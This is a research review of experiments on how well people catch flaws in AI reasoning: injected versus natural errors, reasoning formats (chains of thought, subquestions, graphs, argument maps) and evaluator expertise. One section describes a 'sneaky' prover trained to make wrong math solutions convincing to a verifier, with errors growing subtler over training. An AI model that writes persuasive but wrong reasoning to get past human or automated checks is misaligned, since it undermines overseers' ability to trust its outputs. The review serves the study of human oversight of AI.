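Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested which flaws people notice by putting mistakes into otherwise sound reasoning (*injected errors*). Each of their 800 participants saw one image with a short description of a social situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable. The model GPT-4V wrote the original reasoning, and two people checked it for flaws. The researchers left some texts unaltered and put one flaw into each of the others. They removed a step the verdict depended on (an omission), made one step conflict with another (a contradiction) or added a detail found in neither the image nor the description (an invention).

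| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | d′ | Missed the error and relied on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 15.5% | – | – |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 14.5% |
| Invention | 66.3% | 1.44 | 13.0% |

The d′ values, calculated from the published rates, measure how well people could tell flawed reasoning from unaltered reasoning. The last column counts people who missed the flaw and rated their agreement or trust at 5 or more out of 7.

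People noticed contradictions and inventions much more often than omissions. A contradiction is visible in the text, and participants could compare an invented detail with the image, but nothing in the text marks an omission. Ought's judges also overlooked missing evidence in arguments about film reviews. Some of Park and colleagues' participants may have filled in the missing step because it seemed too obvious to mention. If they filled it in correctly, they made no real mistake, so the 39.4% figure may make readers look worse than they are.

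AI models struggled with omissions too. The six that Park and colleagues tested caught between 30% and 68% of them. In one test, asking a model specifically about missing premises raised its detection rate to 90%, but it then reported errors in half of the unaltered texts. Omissions were also the most common flaw in the six models' own reasoning, according to an AI judge whose verdicts people spot-checked.

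The researchers also varied the tone, using words such as "might" in some texts and "definitely" in others. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged texts and 40.5% of the confident ones, but tone made no clear difference to their agreement or trust. These rates seem to include the unaltered texts, because the rates for the three kinds of flaw alone average 58%. Confident wording may therefore have made people report fewer errors overall, including false alarms, without making them worse at recognizing real flaws.

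### When the reader agrees with the conclusion

Half of the verdicts in the experiment matched the labels in the benchmark, a collection of moral scenarios, and the rest contradicted them. Participants tended to agree with the matching verdicts. When the reasoning was unaltered, they rated their agreement with these at 5.86 out of 7, compared with 2.54 for the contradicting ones.

| Share who reported an error | Verdict matched the label | Verdict contradicted it |
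|---|---|---|
| Unaltered reasoning | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invention | 51% | 78% |

When the verdict was one that most people shared, participants reported real flaws 17 to 27 percentage points less often, but their false alarms, or reports of flaws in sound reasoning, also fell by 23 points. Their d′, a measure of how well they told flawed reasoning from sound, was about 1.3 with shared verdicts and 0.6 with others for omissions, 1.9 and 1.5 for contradictions, and 1.8 and 1.4 for inventions. So people seem to have been no worse at spotting flawed reasoning when they liked the conclusion, but they needed stronger grounds to report a flaw, a change in acceptance bias. The differences in d′ are uncertain because the 4% false-alarm rate for shared verdicts probably represents about four people.

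The comparison is also weak because the AI had to argue for a moral conclusion that most people reject whenever its verdict contradicted the label. Some of the 27% who reported an error in these "unaltered" texts may have had a reasonable objection. Participants also answered the question about errors before they rated their agreement, so noticing a flaw could have lowered their agreement, rather than disagreement leading them to notice flaws. Park and colleagues write that their findings do not show that agreement reduces attention.

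Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test on AI systems that check other models' reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, they gave seven models flawed physics solutions together with a reference answer described as known to be correct. When they replaced the true reference with the solution's own wrong answer, the share of solutions in which the models reported an error fell by 66 percentage points, to 39 points below the share when the models saw no reference. The reasoning was identical each time, so only the match between the reference and the solution's answer can explain the drop. Experimenters could use the same design with human readers.

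### Which step depends on which

To recognize unfaithful reasoning, a reader would need to know which steps influenced later ones. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether 80 people with university degrees could identify these steps. The researchers took reasoning that two models had written for grade-school math problems, deleted a single sentence and had the model regenerate a later one. If its meaning changed, the later sentence depended on the deleted one. Participants saw a sentence and four earlier ones, and had to choose the one whose removal had changed it. As a hint, they also saw the beginning of the changed version.

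Participants chose the correct sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. Neither a technical background nor spending longer on a question made a clear difference. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that sentence was correct only 40% of the time. Participants scored 38% on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and 21% on reasoning from Qwen3, which is slightly worse than guessing.

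One problem was about a man who runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week. Participants had to choose the earlier sentence that explained "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model went on to write about what it should find first. The more natural choice is a sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 meters.

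This example also shows why the experiment is weak evidence about catching errors. A reader who chose the restated problem was wrong about what prompted the sentence but right about what makes it true, which is mainly what an evaluator needs to know. When the researchers deleted the restatement, the model could still read "60 m" in the original question, so the sentence may have had two sources. The method also excluded the immediately preceding sentence, which will often be the most important.

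All the models' answers in Levy and colleagues' study were also correct. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that the steps that influenced an answer can be identified from the text reasonably well when the answer is wrong, but hardly at all when it is right. Levy and colleagues' results are a good reason not to treat reasoning as a record of how a model reached its answer, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a reader can find a false step.

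### Explanations compared with passages

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment with ChatGPT, studied *natural errors*, mistakes that the AI made by itself. Eighty people each judged whether 20 claims were true. The claims came from a set of 200 written to fool readers. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims, and its explanations included its verdict.

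| Shown with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall accuracy was 74% with explanations, 73% with passages and 59% with neither. People took about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half with passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, its explanations made people do worse than they did with no help. Copying ChatGPT's verdict every time would have given 78% accuracy, higher than people achieved with the explanations. The experiment didn't test showing people only the verdict, which might have misled them just as much.

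When participants judged a claim correctly despite a wrong explanation, the most common reason (40.7%) was that ChatGPT had contradicted itself. For example, it rejected the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave those same places of death and burial. Kim and colleagues' participants also relied less on explanations that contradicted themselves. Readers don't have this clue when an explanation invents a fact and stays consistent with it. Park and colleagues' participants noticed inventions fairly often, but they could see the image. In Si and colleagues' experiment, adding the passages to the explanation raised accuracy on ChatGPT's errors from 35% to 43%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

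The last row of the table covers contrastive explanations, in which ChatGPT argued both that the claim was true and that it was false. For a claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, ChatGPT ranked him third in career wins in one text and fifth in the other. Readers could tell from the conflict that one text must be wrong, but not which one, and some chose the wrong one.

Contrastive explanations, which argue both sides, raised accuracy by 21 points when ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when that explanation was right. Because ChatGPT was usually right, overall accuracy works out to about 69%, lower than with ordinary explanations. At these rates, contrastive explanations would improve overall accuracy only if ChatGPT were wrong more than 40% of the time. Part of the loss may have come from hiding ChatGPT's verdict, which was a useful guide. Palod and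 colleagues avoided this by showing the AI's answer next to their two-sided explanations.

### Injected and natural errors

Experimenters who inject errors also decide how visible the errors are. In the maze studies, every wrong route went through a wall, so a careful reader could always find the mistake. As Yeadon and colleagues point out, an inserted flaw need not resemble the errors that models actually make. If injected errors are easier to see, experiments that use them should give the more favorable results. The following experiments compared reasoning with a bare answer:

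| Experiment | Source of the errors | Effect of showing reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, large mazes | Researchers designed the wrong routes | Far fewer wrong answers accepted |
| Kim and colleagues, factual questions | Researchers told a model which answer to defend | More wrong answers accepted |
| Bansal and colleagues, LSAT questions | Researchers wrote the arguments | Lower accuracy when the AI was wrong |
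| Xie and colleagues, two-step questions | Natural | Fewer wrong answers accepted |
| Palod and colleagues, traces | Natural | More right answers accepted, no more wrong ones |
| Fernandes and colleagues, summaries | Natural | No clear change in accuracy |

The largest effect comes from designed errors, but studies of models' own errors also found gains. Cohen and colleagues found a gain with GPT-5's answers to LSAT questions, and Wen and colleagues found large gains when people repaired GPT-4's faulty programs. Friedman and colleagues injected errors that should have been easy to see, yet participants missed many of them. The results fit better with Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when readers can verify the answer.

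*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is a recent test with natural errors. Nineteen undergraduates judged whether answers to competition math problems were correct. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. With 152 verdicts in each condition, this difference could easily be due to chance. The students did so well without the justifications that there was little room for improvement.

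Natural errors are harder to score because researchers must first agree on where the mistake is. In a pilot for Yeadon and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a physics solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. A study that scored people on finding that step would therefore count many defensible answers as wrong. With an injected error, researchers know which step they changed. Lim and colleagues used injected errors to compare six formats for reasoning. This method is reasonable for ranking formats, but it cannot show how often people would catch a model's own mistakes.

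In the main part of their study, Yeadon and colleagues examined errors the models made on their own, using 237 solutions to difficult physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Reviewers found a false step in all 83 solutions with a wrong answer, which supports the view that steps expose errors, at least for experts reading derivations. But 24 of the 154 solutions with a right answer also contained a false step, so someone who rejected every solution with a false step would have rejected 16% of the right answers.

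### Training models to write checkable reasoning

Developers might be able to make natural errors easier to see by training models to write reasoning that people can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier, which learned to tell right solutions to grade-school math problems from wrong ones. In its "helpful" role, the prover earned a reward for right solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that did. The researchers added both kinds of solution to the verifier's training data and repeated the process. Ideally, the verifier would end up accepting every right solution from the helpful prover and rejecting any wrong solution.

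To see whether this helped people too, the researchers gave 75 paid judges 45 seconds per solution and collected 15,983 verdicts. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the company's summary of the work, reports that judges made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model trained only to get right answers as on less optimized solutions. When the model was trained with the new method instead, judges did as well as they had before its training. But its accuracy rose only about half as much as it did with training for right answers alone, a shortfall the researchers call a *legibility tax*.

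The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit for ordinary use. The model trained only to get right answers began solving each problem in several ways and later wrote largely unintelligible text, which no developer would show to users. The experiment also had no condition in which people saw only the answer, so it does not show whether seeing the reasoning helps them judge it.

The sneaky solutions show how errors can become harder to see. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In an early round, the prover calculated the father's age as 5 × 9 = 36, which a reader can reject without looking at the problem. In a later round, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 75. The arithmetic is correct, and only a reader who compares it with the problem will notice that Shawna should be 9. This is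 the same kind of error as in the bridge example.

In a test with ten judges, their accuracy on sneaky solutions fell as training went on. The researchers say the test may be flawed because they showed the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Training an AI on human approval can also make its wrong answers more convincing, even when nobody intends it.

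Kim and Lee (2026) tried to avoid the legibility tax in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They had one model solve the problem and trained a second to rewrite the solution in a form that is easy to check. Accuracy was 57.0% before rewriting and 56.9% after. Their version of OpenAI's method reached 22.3%. The rewritten solution is a post-hoc explanation, but the training penalizes the second model when it makes a wrong answer especially convincing. Kim and Lee did not test the solutions on people.

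Zhu and colleagues looked for ways to improve justifications without further training, again with AI models as the readers. Adding new information helped these readers judge answers, but rewriting a justification in a different style or adding statements of confidence did not. For math, the new information came from having a model compare its solution with other attempts at the same problem and rewrite the justification to show any disagreement. For factual questions, it came from an outside fact-check.

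## Subquestion trees compared with prose

How easily readers find a visible error in the steps may depend on how the steps are displayed. A developer can present the same reasoning as a paragraph, a list of subquestions with subanswers, or a diagram of boxes and arrows. If showing steps helps readers find errors, the more structured displays should help more, because each part has its own result to check.

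Three recent experiments seem to disagree about which format works best. People did best with a plain chain of thought in one and with a graph in another. In the third, a graph helped with word puzzles but not with picture puzzles. However, the experiments changed different things. An experiment can change the *splitting* (whether the reasoning is divided into parts that each have their own result), the *layout* (how those parts are arranged on the page), or the *interaction* (what the reader can do with them, such as moving through them one at a time or opening a box to read more). Most experiments changed at least two of these at once.

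None of the studies tested a strict subquestion tree. The closest displays were an ordered list of subquestions and a branching map of claims.

### Six formats for one problem

Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 solve problems in six formats and asked 50 people recruited in university classes to look for errors. The simplest format was a direct answer, although it evidently included some working, since participants could name faulty steps in it. For the chain-of-thought format, the researchers told the model to think step by step. Another format sampled several chains and took the majority answer. In "plan-and-solve", the model wrote a plan and then carried it out, and in "Buffer of Thoughts" it filled in a general template for that type of problem.

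The remaining format, "least-to-most", is the closest to a subquestion tree. Suppose Elsa has five apples and Anna has two more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. The first subquestion is how many apples Anna has, and the model uses its answer, seven, to reach the total of twelve. The subquestions form a single list without separate branches, and each can use the answers to those before it.

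The problems came from HotpotQA, GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult logic and language puzzles). Lim and colleagues kept only the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats. They then put a single error, either a miscalculation or a false premise, into some of the solutions to nine of these problems. Each participant looked for errors in solutions to one problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without.

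| Format | Errors noticed | False alarms | Right step named, among people who named one | Votes for most helpful format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 |
| Chain of thought | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 11 |
| Several chains | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 0 |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 13 |
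| Subquestions in order | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 11 |
| General template | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 7 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that the plain chain of thought best helps people check answers, and they emphasize that the false-alarm rate for subquestions was about 2.7 times as high. But that ratio compares five people with two, and a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time if the formats were equally good. The false-alarm count also includes people who answered "I cannot determine", so some of them were expressing doubt.

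The discrimination figures are just as uncertain. The d′ calculated from the table is about 2.8 for the chain of thought and 2.2 for subquestions, but the difference of 0.6 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.7. People were also about equally good at naming the faulty step in these two formats. With plans, only 12 of 21 people named the right step, compared with 21 of 22 with the chain of thought, and this difference is harder to attribute to chance. It may arise because a plan and its execution describe the same operation in two places, so a reader who notices the mistake may still point to the wrong place.

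The design makes small differences between formats hard to detect. Someone who sees the same problem six times can find an error by comparing the versions, without checking any of them closely. This seems to have happened, because participants noticed the error in 25 of 26 direct answers, even though that format should give them the least to check. The mix of tasks also varied. Lim and colleagues put errors into HotpotQA solutions only for subquestions and templates, so every chain of thought about a HotpotQA question was correct. GPT-5 also wrote a new solution for each format, so the solutions differed in length, wording and detail as well as structure.

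Dividing the solution into subquestions did not make it any clearer which steps mattered. In a separate task, participants chose the step that led most directly to the answer and a step that introduced an important supporting fact. Lim and colleagues measured how far participants agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on the key step was 0.19 for subquestions and 0.30 for the chain of thought. Agreement on the supporting step was 0.05 for subquestions and 0.07 for the chain of thought.

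### Static text, interactive text, code and graphs

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, avoided repeated exposure by giving each participant only one format and ten different problems. They analyzed results from 125 undergraduates, who judged solutions to GSM8K problems with four to seven steps. A typical problem was to find the area in square feet of a bathroom ten 6-inch tiles wide and twenty long.

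One group read ordinary step-by-step text, and another read the same steps in an interactive version. A third saw the steps as lines of simplified program code, and a fourth saw them as a graph, with quantities in boxes and arrows showing the operations that connected them. Participants who thought a solution was wrong also had to name the faulty step.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step correctly named | Average time per solution |
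|---|---|---|---|
| Static text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than static text on both measures of accuracy, but they did not differ significantly from one another. The differences in time could be due to chance.

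Nine of each participant's ten solutions were wrong, one for each of nine types of error. Someone who rejected every solution without reading it would have scored 90%, more than any of the four groups. This makes it difficult to tell better judgment from greater suspicion. At least with the graph, some of the improvement must come from catching more errors. The published accuracy implies that people rejected at least 84% of wrong solutions with the graph and at most 82% with static text, no matter how often they rejected correct ones. The better results for naming the faulty step also point to real improvement, since a guess among four to seven steps would be right about one time in five.

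The experiment provides very little evidence about how often each format led people to reject correct answers, because participants gave only about 31 verdicts on correct solutions per format. Zhou and colleagues say that a balanced design would have needed 18 solutions per person to cover all nine types of error, and they worried that participants would tire. They could have balanced the design by giving each person fewer types of error.

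The paper also reports the same test statistic, 13.12, for accuracy, for naming the faulty step and for time. This appears to be a mistake, because three different measures would almost never produce identical values. It probably does not overturn the main result, since the separate comparisons with static text have different statistics and support that result.

The static text was already divided into steps, so the experiment did not test the effect of splitting a solution into steps. The interactive formats added the problem and a short summary of its quantities beside the solution, a separate color for each quantity, and buttons for moving through the steps. Together, these features account for the seven-point gain from static to interactive text. The further five-point gain from interactive text to the graph comes closest to showing the effect of layout alone, but it was not statistically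 significant.

The summary may have mattered more than the buttons. Readers can spot some errors, such as using the wrong number from the problem, only by comparing a step with the question, and the summary makes that comparison quick. The colors are a less certain explanation. In an overview of related research, *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) mentions an experiment in which highlighting helped people recognize right answers but could also make wrong ones persuasive.

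### The same argument as text or as a map

An argument map is a diagram with claims in boxes and arrows showing which claims support or oppose others. People have used such maps in teaching and group discussion for decades, and gIBIS, an early computer system for mapping policy debates, dates from 1988. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a map helps people judge an AI's reasoning.

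The designers first asked ten people to try a simple version. Participants complained that boxes full of sentences were like "reading the text again", and that large maps were exhausting to move around. In the final version, the boxes contained short phrases, such as "5am–6am", "walking toward" and "Statue of Liberty". The color and line style of the arrows distinguished support from objection. Readers could open or close branches and see a claim in full by pointing at its box.

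The text version contained the same claims as the map, arranged under headings and bullet points, because GPT-5.4 generated the map first and then derived the text from it. This controls for content much better than Lim and colleagues' experiment did. But the map also had shorter wording and interactive branches, so the two versions differed in more than layout.

The main experiment had 204 participants in four groups. Two groups solved verbal puzzles, such as working out from a list of someone's activities when that person could have gone to the park. The other two solved visual puzzles by completing a grid of shapes. In each pair, one group read the AI's reasoning as text and the other saw it as a map. Participants answered each of 15 questions on their own, read the reasoning and then gave a final answer. For five of the questions, the reasoning supported a wrong answer.

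The following table shows how the results with the map differed from those with text, in percentage points:

| | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI answers accepted | −14 | +11* |
| Right AI answers rejected | +3* | +19 |
| Wrong AI answers replaced by the right one | +13 | −23 |

The figures with asterisks are calculated from the published interaction coefficients, and neither effect was statistically significant. On verbal puzzles, the map reduced overreliance and apparently led people to reject few additional right answers, so it seems to have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. But the overall share of good decisions rose by only about three percentage points, because only a third of the AI's answers were wrong.

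On visual puzzles, people were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had the map. They rejected many more right answers and probably accepted more wrong ones too. Persuasiveness alone doesn't explain this, because a more persuasive AI should have led them to reject fewer right answers.

The map helped more on hard verbal puzzles, where it cut overreliance by 20 points and raised corrections by 18 points. It had no clear effect on easy ones. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that an explicit structure helps only when the reasoning is demanding enough. That fits the view that displays help when they make a difficult check easier, but an effect on easy puzzles would have been hard to detect because each participant saw only one easy puzzle with a wrong AI answer.

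### Why the map worked for only one kind of puzzle

Wang and colleagues explain the reversal by suggesting that a diagram helps when its structure matches the problem's. In a verbal puzzle, each box can hold one inference and the arrows can show what it depends on. A visual puzzle requires the reader to compare shapes, so someone using the diagram must keep the picture in mind while reading abstract phrases about it.

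The errors in the AI's reasoning suggest a more specific reason. Before the main experiment, two coders examined 180 maps, 60 of which argued for wrong answers. Half of those 60 drew a wrong conclusion from valid evidence, most commonly in the verbal puzzles. In 43% of them, the evidence was false or invented, especially in the visual puzzles. A map's arrows direct readers to the links between claims, where the verbal errors tended to be. They do not help readers spot a false claim about a shape's size or shade, because readers must check that against the picture.

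The participants' comments support this. People who solved visual puzzles with the map asked for highlighting in the picture, and so did more than a quarter of those who commented on the text version. The experiment shows that this kind of abstract map is unsuitable for visual puzzles, but other diagrams might work well, such as one that points to the relevant shapes.

People also spent less time on each visual puzzle with the map (28.2 seconds) than with text (36.7 seconds), even though they found the map more demanding. They may have felt they understood the reasoning before checking it. On verbal puzzles, they spent about the same time with both formats.

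### People who enjoy thinking

A map may help only readers who are willing to study it, so Wang and colleagues measured *need for cognition*, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Participants rated four statements, including one about preferring complex problems to simple ones.

Among people who solved verbal puzzles, those who scored above the median accepted wrong answers 19.5 percentage points less often with the map than with text. Those who scored lower showed no reliable difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that the map's structure helps only when people put in effort.

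Their fuller analysis, which uses everyone's exact score and covers both kinds of puzzle, is less encouraging. For each standard deviation of need for cognition, the map's effect shifted by about 14 percentage points toward accepting fewer wrong answers, but also by about 7 points toward rejecting more right ones. Each participant saw five wrong answers and ten right ones, so these shifts amount to about 0.7 fewer wrong answers accepted and 0.7 more right answers rejected, which cancel out. This explains why need for cognition did not significantly change the map's effect on good decisions overall.

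With the map, people who enjoy thinking may therefore have become stricter more than they became better at judging. The evidence for any such pattern is thin. Wang and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, and Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted a similar influence in their large mazes but did not find it.

### Steps that a reader can check separately

In ordinary prose, a step often depends on something several lines earlier. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to remove this difficulty by having a model write self-contained steps, each stating its goal, premises and result. Readers could click on a step to highlight the earlier steps it depended on.

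Eighty people recruited online judged four GSM8K solutions by the model Llama 3.3, two of them right and two wrong. The errors were the model's own, unlike those in the three experiments described so far. When participants rejected a solution, they wrote feedback and the model tried again.

| | Self-contained steps | Ordinary chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 37 | 43 |
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
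| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Correct verdicts | 62% | 68% |
| People who recognized at least one of the two mistakes | 13 (35%) | 24 (56%) |
| Mistakes successfully corrected, among those people | 36% | 60% |

People rated the self-contained steps significantly easier to use and more useful, but did worse with them on all three measures of performance. Schröppel found no significant difference in verdicts or corrections. The gap in how many people recognized a mistake, a number that comes from the group sizes in the published results, would be that large by chance about 6% of the time. The experiment is too small to show that the new format made performance worse, but it gives no sign that the format improved it.

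Length is a likely reason. Self-contained steps must repeat information that prose can leave implicit, and the model's responses, including the markup needed for the display, were about three times as long as ordinary chains of thought. This repetition can make the whole solution more tiring to check, even if each step is easier to check on its own.

*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) describes a different use of separate steps. In a preliminary study, people analyzed data through an ordinary chat, where the AI's replies averaged 24 lines of code and 134 words of interpretation. They often lost track of the AI's assumptions, and some wanted an undo button.

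The researchers built two alternatives. "Stepwise" divided the analysis into subgoals and, for each one, showed the AI's assumptions and let the user edit them before the AI wrote the code and continued. "Phasewise" showed all the assumptions first, then a plan for the whole analysis, and finally the code. Stepwise gave people less to read at a time and more chances to intervene, while Phasewise gave them more control over the overall plan.

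Unlike a finished subquestion tree, this kind of interaction lets a user correct a mistake before it affects the final answer. In the rice example, a user could correct 850 grams to 750 before the AI calculated the price. The interaction also changes the evaluator's job from judging an answer to helping produce one.

Eighteen experienced Python users tried both systems and an ordinary chat version. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI failed every task in ten trial runs on each system, and participants knew they were responsible for finding its mistakes. As in Wen and colleagues' experiment with faulty programs, participants therefore had no correct work to reject by mistake. Researchers can use such a study to explore how people find and repair errors, but not to learn whether people would leave a correct answer alone.

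### Separating splitting, layout and interaction

The experiments look less contradictory when one compares what each of them changed.

| Comparison | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues: chain of thought and subquestions | Splitting, wording | No clear difference |
| Schröppel: chain of thought and self-contained steps | Splitting, length, interaction | No clear difference, but lower scores |
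| Zhou and colleagues: static and interactive text | Interaction, colors, problem summary | Better |
| Zhou and colleagues: interactive text and graph | Layout | No clear difference |
| Wang and colleagues: text and map | Layout, shorter wording, interaction | Better on verbal puzzles, worse on visual ones |

Nothing in this table shows that splitting alone helps people judge an answer. Yet Wen and colleagues found very large benefits when they split faulty programs into smaller functions. The most plausible explanation is that the chains of thought in the newer experiments were already split. A solution to a grade-school math problem has a few short steps, and the reader can check the result of most of them. Turning those steps into questions adds words but little information. A long program, by contrast, may have no obvious divisions until someone splits it into functions.

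If so, subquestion trees should be most useful for long answers whose parts are hard to pick out in prose. The existing comparisons provide little evidence about such answers. Lim and colleagues' solutions averaged 3.8 steps and Zhou and colleagues' had at most seven, whereas GPT-4 wrote 15 subquestions about the benefits of public transport. Longer answers also create more opportunities for false alarms, which the trees' advantage would have to outweigh.

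Interaction looks more promising, but only because of results from one package of features. Schröppel's display was also interactive but produced no measurable gain. Conklin and North plan to compare ordinary chat, chat with raw reasoning, and a workspace that links the reasoning to a graph, using both right and wrong advice. They also propose removing individual features, such as the links between dependent steps, to find out what each contributes.

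The share of wrong answers may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Suppose a structured display makes readers more suspicious, so that they catch 90% of wrong answers instead of 80% but also reject 25% of right answers instead of 10%. Their discrimination barely changes, with a d′ of about 2.0 instead of 2.1. The effect on accuracy nevertheless depends on the mix:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Accuracy with prose | Accuracy with the structured display |
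|---|---|---|
| 90%, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment | 81% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 85% | 82.5% |
| 10% | 89% | 76.5% |

The same display would look clearly better in one experiment and worse in another. These numbers are invented, and greater suspicion doesn't fully explain Zhou and colleagues' results, because their participants also got better at naming the faulty step. But a developer whose AI is usually right should be cautious about adopting a display whose benefits have been shown mainly on wrong answers.

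### Preference and performance

Several of these experiments, most clearly Wang and colleagues', suggest that people are more satisfied with displays that make their judgment worse. On verbal puzzles, where the map improved judgment, people were less satisfied with it than with text (by 0.76 points on a seven-point scale) and found it less usable. On visual puzzles, where the map made judgment worse, they were more satisfied with it (by 0.74 points), more engaged and more likely to call it helpful. Separate groups rated the two formats, so no participant compared them and chose the worse one.

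The ratings may partly reflect what people thought of the AI. Among those who used the map for verbal puzzles, 23% linked their confidence in the design to the accuracy of the AI's reasoning, compared with 6% for visual puzzles. One participant wrote, "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic." A display that reveals mistakes can make the whole system seem worse, even though evaluators need to see those mistakes.

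Lim and colleagues' results are weaker evidence of a conflict than their summary suggests. The plan format was voted most helpful by 13 to 11, which is a very small margin. When participants rated each format separately, they rated the chain of thought highest for ease of understanding and for how far they would rely on it. They also chose it most often as the format that made errors easiest to detect. More participants chose subquestions for making errors easy to *locate* (13, compared with 10 for the chain of thought) and for encouraging critical evaluation (16, compared with 6), but people performed no better with them.

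In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, participants' ratings mostly matched their performance. The graph group gave the highest ratings for understanding, finding errors and overall satisfaction, and it also had the best results. Ratings and performance may have matched because nearly every solution was wrong and participants had been asked to find the mistakes. A display that made mistakes easy to find helped them succeed. Someone who wants a quick answer from an AI may find the same mistakes a nuisance.

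## What the evaluator already knows

People who know a subject can judge the same reasoning steps differently from people who don't. Researchers disagree about whether experts or novices should benefit more from seeing the steps. Experts might benefit most because they can recognize a false step, or they might benefit least because they can often judge the answer without seeing the reasoning. Novices have more to learn from the steps, but they are also easier to mislead.

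Research on AI advice in general suggests that experts accept too little of it and novices too much. According to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experienced radiologists are more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicts their first diagnosis, and novices are more likely to follow bad advice. If expertise had no other effect, it would change only how readily people accept advice (acceptance bias). It would be more useful if expertise also helped them tell correct advice from incorrect (discrimination), and even more useful if the AI's reasoning steps contributed to that.

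"Expertise" can also mean several things. A dermatologist has *general expertise* about rashes. A layperson who has seen the same photograph of a rash in a magazine has *familiarity with the item*. A parent who knows that the child started a new medicine last week has *knowledge the AI lacks*, unless someone told it. Familiarity can matter even among people with the same schooling. In Palod and colleagues' study of exam problems, reasoning traces helped participants who could not solve a problem and seemed to harm those who thought they knew the answer.

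Researchers can measure what people already know by asking for their answer before showing them the AI's. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) did this with quiz teams, who agreed on a guess before seeing their AI teammates' guesses and explanations. Comparing a team's two answers measures the combined effect of the AI's guesses and explanations, not the effect of the explanations alone. An earlier quiz experiment, *What can AI do for me* (2018), recruited both experts and novices, but only the experts played competitively, so a difference between the groups could come from the setting rather than their expertise.

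### Why both predictions are reasonable

Signal detection theory can produce either prediction. Suppose a reader has some ability to judge answers from their own knowledge and gets separate information from the steps. If the two sources are independent and the reader weighs them as well as possible, then:

combined d′ = √(d′ from own knowledge² + d′ from the steps²)

The following figures are invented. Accuracy assumes that half the answers are right and that the reader's threshold is neutral.

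| | d′ from own knowledge | d′ from the steps | Combined d′ | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, steps anyone can check | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 60% | 71% |
| Expert, steps anyone can check | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 84% | 87% |
| Novice, steps that need expertise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 60% | 64% |
| Expert, steps that need expertise | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 84% | 92% |

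Novices gain more than experts from steps that anyone can check, because experts already know most of what those steps contain, but experts gain more when only they can follow the steps. Real readers also differ in how much fluent text lowers their threshold, which the formula does not include.

Earlier experiments fit the first case or fall in between. Fact-checking briefs helped crowdworkers more than they helped graduate students. Splitting faulty programs into functions helped expert and less skilled programmers about equally.

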